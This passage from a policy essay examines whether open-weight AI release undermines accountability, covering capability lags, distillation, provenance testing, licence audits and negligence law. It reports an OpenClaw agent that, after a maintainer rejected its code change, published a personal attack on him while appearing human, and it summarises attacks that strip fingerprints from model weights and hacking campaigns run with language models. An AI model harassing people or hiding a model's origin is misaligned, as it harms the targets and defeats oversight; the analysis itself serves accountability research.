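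By September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index because American companies had released newer models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which lowered the Chinese models' position a little. Fedasiuk's claim was reasonable for general benchmarks in the weeks after K3's launch, but it didn't hold for cybersecurity, and it soon stopped holding for general benchmarks too.

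### From months to multiples

A lag in months doesn't show how much less a follower's model can do. That also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The evaluator METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as a follower four months behind can, and about 3.9 times as long as one seven months behind.

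These ratios are only illustrative, because they combine different skills. METR's doubling time comes largely from software tasks, while the lags of four and seven months come from AISI's cybersecurity tests. A better calculation takes both numbers from the same skill. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for recent models and a lag of 5.7 months for the open model GLM-5, so the ratio is 2. The best closed models in that study completed half of the tasks that take an expert a little over three hours, so GLM-5 would complete half of the tasks that take an expert about an hour and a half.

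Even this figure depends on how much computing each model gets. When the testers reran the tasks that one closed model had failed and let it process more text, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is larger than the gap between the open and closed models. The formula is still useful because it shows that a constant lag means a growing advantage if the leaders begin to improve faster.

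### What helps followers catch up

More efficient training doesn't seem to explain such short lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about one-eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have had to halve the computing needed about every seven weeks to account for this, whereas the image recognition research that Pilz and colleagues cite found a halving every nine months.

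The comparison is rough. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, algorithms for language may improve faster than those for images, and K2.5 may look better on public benchmarks than it is. But the difference is large enough to suggest that followers also benefit from leaders' earlier work.

Released weights probably don't explain how Chinese laboratories keep up with the American frontier, since the best American models are closed. Weights matter more among the followers. A developer that is far behind can start from DeepSeek's model, as Rakuten did in Japan, instead of training its own from scratch.

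**Published research** spreads methods that no one can work out from a model's weights. Chinese laboratories learn from one another's papers and releases, and they can read whatever American companies still publish. Bostrom had this kind of openness in mind, and a company can practise it without releasing a model.

Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, as Amodei argued in the post Anthropic published in July. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead of it. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction.

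Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and text written by American models is common on the internet. A laboratory that used some of a rival model's answers may also have made important improvements of its own.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other things. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would see few good examples. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. Moonshot may have put less effort into training K3 for cyberattacks.

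Distillation also changes the leader's choice in the game. Suppose the follower in the first example can gain 1 by distilling the leader's closed model. The leader's margin is then 2 whether it opens or stays closed. If the follower could gain more than 1, the leader would do better to publish and at least collect the benefits of openness. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American developers of open models, which would turn some of this loss into income.

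Access to chips limits how much open release can help followers catch up. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to surpass American companies' models unless it obtains American chips. This fits Bostrom's prediction that computing power matters more once everyone has similar methods. Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, but new American rules restrict this, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

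Nobody has established how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the lag of Chinese models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six, as the United States restricts access to chips and companies guard against distillation. If so, distillation and foreign computing power together now shorten the lag by three to six months. The next year will partly test this forecast, but both restrictions tightened in autumn 2026, so a longer lag wouldn't show which one caused it.

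Open release most clearly affects everyone behind the best open model. A company in Brazil or Poland might need years to train a model that is a few months behind the frontier, but it can use an open one as soon as it has somewhere to run it. To build the next model, it still needs the chips, data and engineers it lacked before.

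## What accountability requires and whether open release removes it

A developer's loss of control over a published model doesn't by itself mean that nobody answers for the harm the model does, though the accountability argument depends on that inference. A court can hold a carmaker liable for faulty brakes in a car it sold five years ago, even though the carmaker no longer controls the car. Whether the same is true of a published model depends on what accountability requires and who can still provide it after release.

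### What accountability means

Mark Bovens gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the accountability of European Union institutions. He describes it as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body, that can demand an explanation. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

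The forum doesn't have to impose any consequences, but Bovens thinks they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone but can still get people redress. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation.

Responsibility and liability are easy to confuse with accountability. A driver who scrapes a parked car at night and leaves unseen is responsible for the damage but isn't accountable, because nobody knows whom to ask. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone. If a company settles a lawsuit on condition that nobody discusses the case, it meets its liability without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse liability with responsibility, and that focusing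 on who must pay overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility.

Transparency means making information available. A factory that publishes its emissions daily is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody has the authority to question it. Control means being able to direct what happens. A haulage company can control its drivers' speed by fitting limiters to its lorries, without any driver having to explain anything. The carmaker, by contrast, is accountable for cars it no longer controls.

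### The problem of many hands

Accountability is hard to establish when many people contribute to a result. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and chose.

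Bovens describes how forums deal with the problem. They can treat the organisation as one actor, call on its head to answer for everyone, hold every member answerable for what the organisation did, or judge each person's own contribution. A court that can't tell which engineer caused a fault can still make the company pay.

That shortcut doesn't work when the people involved don't belong to the same organisation, as when a developer publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes it and a firm sells the result. Often they have no contract with one another either. A forum then has to judge each contribution separately. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

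The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that can arise when several people contribute to an outcome. In a responsibility void, none of them is responsible for it. In fragmented responsibility, they are responsible for different features of it. The accountability argument holds only if open release produces something like a void. If release only fragments responsibility, the injured person has several parties to pursue, each for part of what happened.

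### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. The barriers can help show how open release affects accountability, though the paper isn't specifically about open release.

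| Barrier | Why nobody answers | Likely effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Too many people and components contributed | Worse, because strangers can alter the model and pass it on |
| Bugs | People accept errors as a natural hazard of software | Mixed, because outsiders can study an error but can't correct every copy |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine | Worse if the person running it is anonymous |
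| Ownership without liability | Companies keep their property rights but disclaim responsibility for harm | Different, because the developer gives up much of its control and may still disclaim responsibility |

The problem of many hands is the barrier that open release most clearly worsens. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies already build on models trained by others, which are the work of many people. Each further round of fine-tuning adds another group. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through these stages as a technical challenge that people can address, so they don't think many hands make accountability impossible.

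Machine learning makes it easier to excuse errors as bugs, because even good models make mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. Its makers can say that any tumour it misses falls within the expected 6%. Published weights make this excuse somewhat easier to challenge, because an investigator can run thousands of similar images through the same model and check whether it misses tumours more often in some patients than in others.

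The fourth barrier applies to closed services at least as much as to open models. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, found that companies selling access to AI over the internet reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will, and that their contracts disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use those services. A developer that publishes its weights may disclaim just as much responsibility, but it can't withdraw the model from people who depend on it.

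### How developers pass responsibility along

People who build AI often think preventing harm is someone else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to expect someone earlier or later in the supply chain to deal with it.

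One interviewee who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and can't stop a buyer from using the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demonstration from open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for those parts and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. A technical lead at a virtual reality company with defence clients worked close to the finished product but still saw certain social questions as other people's work. He was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, because this let him ignore those questions.

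Open release can make this easier by removing personal contact. An employee working on an open-source machine-learning framework said he knew all its current clients, but expected to lose track of them once it was public and had perhaps 10,000. Another interviewee's company offered its framework both as an open download and to people who signed up with an email address. He preferred sign-ups because the company knew who those users were and could contact them.

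The study is small and recruited some of its participants through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. It also found exceptions. A team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and discussed how it might upset users. But the interviews show that people can pass responsibility to others even when they work for ordinary companies with contracts and known customers.

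Cobbe and colleagues explain part of this by how little each company knows about the rest of the chain. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor doesn't know who is involved. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps their partners, but little about anyone further away. For example, a developer may not know that a customer's customer uses its model to screen job applicants. If that company also doesn't know how the developer trained or tested the model, nobody knows enough to judge the risk.

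Open release lets the screening company test the model as thoroughly as it likes and so learn more about what it is using. But the developer may not even know that the company exists.

### Who has control after a release

The first premise of the accountability argument is that release ends the developer's control. This is largely true of copies people have already downloaded. The developer can still set licence terms, warn users about flaws and decide what goes into the next version, but none of this lets it stop someone who ignores the licence.

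Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, accepts most of this premise but rejects the conclusion. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), published during the dispute over Kimi K3, he argues that release divides control among several parties, and that each should answer for its own decisions:

- The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release.
- The repository, such as Hugging Face, controls what it tells users about a model's origin and how it checks the files.
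- The product builder controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records.
- The user controls deliberate misuse.

For example, a model might write a command that deletes a company's database, but the command can run only if the people who built and configured the system allowed it. Those people could have prevented the damage even though they had no part in training the model.

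Buytaert's experience with Drupal is similar. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, that person is responsible for the fraud. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team decides how to handle it and keeps it secret until a fix is ready. Buytaert would regulate AI the way governments regulate driving. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

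Buytaert is right that others can still have control after a developer loses it. When ordinary use of AI causes harm, someone downstream of the developer could usually have prevented it. The comparison with Drupal is weaker for deliberate misuse, because website owners usually want security fixes, whereas someone who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them back.

Dividing control also gives each party someone else to blame. The product builder can say it relied on the description of a fine-tuned model, the person who fine-tuned the model can say it was only an experiment, and the developer can say the altered model is no longer its own. All three statements may be true. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk can come from how several companies' technologies interact, so no single decision explains it. The paper suggests considering each party's contribution,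 knowledge and ability to prevent harm as well as its control. This would leave developers with more responsibility than Buytaert's principle might suggest, because a developer often knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, even after giving up control of it.

Buytaert's principle works worst when nobody after the developer wants to prevent the harm. Suppose a published model could guide someone through making a biological weapon. A person who downloads it for that purpose doesn't need a product builder to set permissions, and won't install any safeguards. The developer's decision to publish may then have been the last reliable chance to prevent the attack.

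Buytaert concedes this and would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would be. Even then, his second condition could be hard to meet, because a ban at home may achieve little if a laboratory in another country is about to publish an equally capable model.

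Despite his concession, the developer could still be answerable for such an attack. It chose to publish, and a forum could ask what it had tested and what it knew. Bovens points out that actors often change their behaviour in advance because they expect a forum to judge them. A developer that expected serious consequences for a reckless release would have a reason to test more carefully. If developers lose control of a model once they release it, it is important that someone can make them answer for the decision to release.

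### One injury, followed through the chain

Imagine a company publishes a model that warns people about dangerous household chemicals. A stranger using a false name fine-tunes it to give shorter answers, doesn't notice that this also removes most of the warnings, and uploads the result to a public repository. A small firm builds the altered model into a cleaning advice app. A customer follows the app's advice, mixes two products that together give off a toxic gas, and ends up in hospital.

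| Who | What it should explain | To whom | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app firm | Why it chose this model and how it tested the advice | The customer, a court or a consumer regulator | Money, customers, perhaps the whole business |
| The stranger | What the fine-tuning changed and whether anyone tested it | The repository, or a court if someone finds the stranger | The account, and more only if someone identifies the stranger |
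| The repository | What it checked and what it told users about the model | Its users, perhaps a court | Reputation and users |
| The original developer | What it knew about how easily fine-tuning removes warnings | The public, perhaps a regulator or a court | Reputation, and money if the law makes it liable |

The app firm is clearly accountable. It can be identified, it sold the app to the customer, and it could have found the problem by asking the app a few obvious questions. So open release doesn't remove all accountability in this case. But the firm can't fully explain what happened, because it doesn't know what the stranger did to the model.

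The stranger made the change that led to the injury but has the least to lose. The repository can delete the file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can truthfully say that the model it released would have warned the customer. That defence is good if nobody could have predicted the stranger's mistake, but weak if the developer's own tests had shown that light fine-tuning often removes such warnings.

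A strict version of Buytaert's principle could leave the customer to cover the stranger's share. Suppose the injury costs $100,000, and a judge holds the stranger 50% responsible, the app firm 40% and the developer 10%. If each pays only its own share and nobody can find the stranger, the customer bears $50,000. If the developer is also out of reach in another country, the customer bears $60,000. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms with many contributors. Under this rule, whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays, even without proof of fault. The customer might then recover the full $100,000 from the app firm, if the firm has the money.

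The result is worse without a firm. If the customer had downloaded the altered model and run it at home, the only parties left to hold responsible would be the stranger, the repository and the developer, none of whom sold the customer anything. If someone else had used the model anonymously to harm the customer, there might be nobody the customer could pursue who was clearly at fault. So the accountability argument is stronger when people run altered models themselves than when an identifiable business provides them to the public.

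An incident in 2026 shows what can happen when nobody can identify the person running an AI system. An agent built on OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. After a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and social media account and appeared to be human, and the person behind it remained unidentified for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

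In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) checked OpenClaw for 20 conditions that they think make accountability unachievable, and found 17. The conditions include responsibility spread across several organisations, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable, but that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. If OpenClaw had required each agent to display its operator's verified name, the volunteer would have known whom to ask.

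It is also unclear whether the incident involved open weights, because OpenClaw's code is open but the model that powers an agent can be closed. Someone who uses a closed model can hide from the public just as well, although the company that sells access may have records of who they are.

### Whether inspection makes open models more accountable

One could instead argue that open release increases accountability because outsiders can inspect the model. The industry letter makes a similar point about researchers repairing flaws.

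Open release makes independent inspection easier. Cooper and colleagues report that companies selling AI systems have refused independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Anyone with suitable hardware can test K3 without Moonshot's permission, and researchers can repeat the same test on the same weights years later, whereas a closed developer may have changed or retired its model by then. Access to a model's files can also reveal facts that a company didn't advertise, such as Rakuten's use of DeepSeek V3.

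These advantages mostly help with explanation, and only with part of it. Testing K3 can show how it responds to a request for help with a cyberattack, but not what Moonshot knew before the release or why it decided to go ahead. Bovens's definition requires the actor to explain its own conduct, so a forum still needs the power to question the developer. He considers transparency an important precondition for accountability, but not enough by itself.

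Another of his articles, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, helps explain why people may disagree about this. Some people use "accountable" to praise an organisation that behaves well, for example by being open about its work. Others use it to mean that a forum can call the organisation to account. A developer that publishes its weights and documents its tests may deserve the praise even if no forum can call it to account.

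The objection to open release is mainly about consequences. Suppose researchers examine the altered model from the cleaning app and find out exactly how it lost its warnings. The customer would then have an explanation, and other firms would know to avoid it. But even with better inspection, the stranger would face no penalty, and anyone with a copy could keep using the model.

Inspection can lead to informal consequences, which count in Bovens's definition. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said his company had cancelled a customer's contract after news reports that the customer was using the company's software unethically. He thought it did so because a bad reputation reduces profits. A well-known developer that publishes a dangerous model might also lose business because of a bad reputation, but the stranger could open a new account under another name.

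## Tracing harm to a model, a modifier and a user

The second premise of the accountability argument is that investigators cannot trace a harm to the model, modifier and user that produced it. Tracing a harm, or attribution, means identifying which model produced the output, where that model came from, and who ran it.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. In the cleaning app example, the customer knows who ran the model because the firm's name is on the app, and the firm can look up which model gave the advice. Neither fact shows who fine-tuned the model and removed the warnings. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, investigated LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its commands. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the program contacted Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model. CERT-UA therefore knew the model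 and its developer, but still had to work out who the attackers were.

### Which model produced the output

When a company hosts a model, it can trace harm directly from its own records. It can store each request and reply with the time, the model's version and the account that sent the request. If the model wrote a threatening letter, the company can search the stored replies for the text and find the account.

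Tracing harm through a host's records fails if the host kept none or if nobody knows which company to ask. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's models were behind a July 2026 intrusion only the week after disclosing it, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). An account identifies a person only if its details are real. People who run a model on their own machines hold the only records and can delete them.

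Without records, an investigator has only the text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way for a developer to test whether its model, or a derivative of it, produced a given text. Developers train models on examples in a random order, and later examples leave a stronger trace. If the text overlaps more with later examples than with earlier ones, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because an unrelated model's training had nothing to do with that order. The developer can also retrain copies of its model on reshuffled examples and check whether the text fits the original better than the copies.

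Both methods require the training data, which most developers keep private, so an outside investigator would need the developer's help. A positive result also identifies a family of models, not a specific one, since any derivative could have written the text.

### What repositories record about a model's origins

An open model and the models derived from it can form a large family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and mapped the parents their uploaders had declared. One IBM model's family had 147 members in five generations. To find out who removed a safeguard from a fifth-generation model, an investigator might have to examine every step back to IBM.

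A map of which models derive from which is only as accurate as what uploaders declare. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a parent model and doesn't verify the ones they name. They cite research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models, though some of those are original models with no parent. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of people who publish models and 45% of developers who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing. Respondents relied more on a model's description and its publisher's reputation than on technical checks.

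A model with a short recorded ancestry may just have poor records. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 datasets, models and other components behind Olmo 3 Instruct, which has extensive public documentation. Some were eight steps back. Documentation also tends to get shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had descriptions whose wording suggests a program wrote them.

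Licences also change between parent and derivative. They differed in about 15% of 320,065 links in which the uploader had named the parent, or nearly 48,000 cases, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Uploaders who changed that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions on use. Naming the parent therefore doesn't ensure that the developer's conditions reach the next user.

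### Missing licence texts and notices

Permissive licences could help investigators trace models. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and the copyright notice. If everyone complied, any product that contained a model would come with the name of the model's developer.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often this happens. They began with 1.9 million Hugging Face models listed in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with their ancestors. They then kept only models with declared training datasets and searched GitHub for Python programs that load them. This gave 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 chains, all three parts had a permissive label. A scanning program searched the files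 of each part for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text.

| Part of the chain | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the two sites explains much of the difference. Users usually add a separate licence file on GitHub, but put a licence label in the model's description on Hugging Face. Big organisations did no better, as only 7 of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed verified organisations had both the text and the notice.

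The team then checked whether applications kept the notice from the few models that had both. They did in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by some of the same researchers (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that restrictive terms were replaced with permissive ones in 35.5% of links between models and applications.

A model can sometimes be traced even when its notice is missing. Jewitt and colleagues matched applications to models by finding the model's name in the application's public code. Some of these applications may download the model from Hugging Face when they start instead of including a copy, in which case leaving out the notice may not breach the licence. But the audit covers an unusually transparent part of the market. Only 7.1% of the original 1.9 million models declared their training data, and a company that sells an app usually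 keeps its code private, so an investigator may have neither a notice nor a model name in the code.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If nobody has declared a model's origin, an investigator can compare it with possible parents. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the replies:

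1. Choose random short prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is unsuitable, because almost any model would continue with "be".
2. Record the first token that each model produces: the suspect, the possible parents and a set of unrelated control models.
3. Calculate how often each of the others agrees with the suspect.
4. Name the best-matching possible parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other model does.

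The measure of agreement is simple:

agreement = prompts with the same first token ÷ all prompts

The controls show how often unrelated models agree by coincidence. Suppose the suspect matches one possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts. If the next closest model matches on 1,200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If that model matches on 1,480, the difference is too small to show descent. Each extra comparison makes a false alarm more likely, so the test requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

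Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. Using more prompts uncovered more derivatives but also produced more false positives, because the test picked up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four controls chosen at random from the more varied of two collections, over 90% of the parents identified were wrong.

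These models had at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had altered them to evade the test. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests a different approach on models with up to 14 billion weights. Students who give the same odd wrong answers in an exam have probably copied, while shared correct answers prove little. Stemma applies this idea to models. It picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does, then counts how often the suspected derivative gives the same answers.

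On 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same false alarm rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. Much of that shortfall seems to come from prompt format, since many suspect models received the prompts as chat messages while the source model received plain text. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

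Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when an investigator has no suspect. Suppose 20 of 10,000 models descend from a dangerous one. At Stemma's rates, a search would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

An investigator who has a suspect model's weights can compare them directly with those of possible parent models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main benchmark and raised no false alarms in 107 wrong pairings, though a benchmark this small can't show that errors are rare. The tool can also estimate the proportions in which someone merged several models. It can't detect distillation, because a student model shares no weights with its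 teacher, and it can't examine a model that a company offers only as a service.

Bin Adil and Aamir wanted a test that anyone could repeat, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that Pangu was a derivative. The online repository holding the group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers.

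### Marks that developers plant in the weights

A developer can also prepare for a dispute before releasing a model, for instance by training it to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect service gives that answer, it is probably running the model or a derivative. Researchers call these marks watermarks or fingerprints, although "fingerprint" can also mean a trait nobody planted.

People who want to hide a model's origin can often defeat the marks. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks that completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. *iSeal* (2025) explains that once a developer has revealed the secret prompt and answer to prove its case, someone can train the model to forget them. The paper's own scheme encrypts the mark and survived every attack in tests where all the earlier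 methods failed. However, the schemes that Nasery and colleagues broke had also looked robust until someone designed attacks specifically for them.

Even a mark that nobody could remove would not identify the modifier, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same mark. A mark in the cleaning app would lead to the original developer, not to the stranger who removed the warnings. Descent tests can likewise show that one model came from another, but not who made the change.

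### How Cursor's use of Kimi came to light

In March 2026 Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 and promoted its "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by routing the tool's internet traffic through a program on their own computer and seeing the model's identifier.

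When Cursor acknowledged this, one of its vice-presidents said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had therefore failed to tell customers what Composer 2 was built on, but there was no sign that it had stolen the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later published a paper on how it had trained Composer 2.

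A name left in the traffic revealed Cursor's parent model, much as configuration files had revealed Rakuten's use of DeepSeek. If Cursor had changed the name, outsiders might have needed a descent test, and Nikolić and colleagues say that extensive further training like Cursor's can hide a parent. Nobody knows how many companies have removed such clues, because the public hears only about companies that left them in.

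### Who ran the model

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker who had used DeepSeek and other models to attack servers. DeepSeek directed the automated attacks, all of which failed, while three attacks the hacker carried out by hand succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026).

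The hacker's AI agent had accidentally made its files public. Unit 42 used the session logs and settings in those files to establish which models the hacker had used and how. It also linked the operation to two aliases and to a Chinese speaker in the city of Zhuhai, and used that person's GitHub activity to describe the person, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. The researchers found the user by ordinary means, without relying on anything in DeepSeek's weights.

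The LAMEHUG investigation also started with ordinary evidence. CERT-UA found the malware after people reported suspicious emails from compromised accounts, and linked the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group (The Hacker News, 2025). The malware queried Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the company might have had records of the requests even though the model's weights were public.

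These cases support one reply to the accountability argument, which is that untraceable weights may matter little because investigators usually identify criminals through their servers, accounts and payments. A hacker who runs a model privately still has to connect to the victim's computer, and a fraudster still has to collect the money. Investigators need this kind of detective work with closed models too. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, describes four groups that used Anthropic's closed models as well as DeepSeek's open ones. The security company CrowdStrike could study them because all four had left their servers open to the public.

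But that also makes these groups a biased sample, because more careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports. None of these investigations seems to have depended on following payments, so the cases support the reply's point about servers and accounts better than its point about money. Linking an attack to an alias or a state-backed group also does not identify a person whom a court could try.

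The reply is weaker when the harm requires no servers or payments. Someone who plans a poisoning with a model running on a laptop doesn't have to contact anyone online. Police might still find the person through witnesses or the purchase of the poison, and a seized laptop might contain the conversation. A hosted service could have kept a copy that the poisoner couldn't delete.

The reply is weakest for modifiers. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result may never attack anyone or earn money from it, so there may be no victim's computer to examine and no payment to trace. If the uploader used a false name, the repository's account records may be the only lead. The second premise is too broad for users, whom investigators can often find in other ways, but it can easily be true of the person who made the model dangerous.

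## Who can be made to answer in law

The accountability argument's third premise is that even if investigators trace a harm, nobody can penalise those responsible. In principle, a court can order compensation or a prison sentence, and a regulator can fine a company or make it withdraw a product. How real these threats are depends on whether the responsible party is the developer, the person who modified the model, the host, the company that built a product on it or the user.

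### Negligence and the decision to publish

An injured person who has no contract with a developer can sue it in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, under existing American law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The claimant has to prove four things:

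- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the injury.
- Harm: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally has a duty of care, so a developer that publishes weights probably has one. Judges can make exceptions on policy grounds. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether customers have valid driving licences. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only specific products should create liability, not the general models behind them. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for foreseeable misuse indefensible. But he accepts that courts may have to limit the duty, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee every misuse or insure against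 it.

To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often use a test from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. Skipping a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million testing how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards and fixing the weaknesses it finds. If that work would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, it would save $5 million on average, so skipping it looks negligent.

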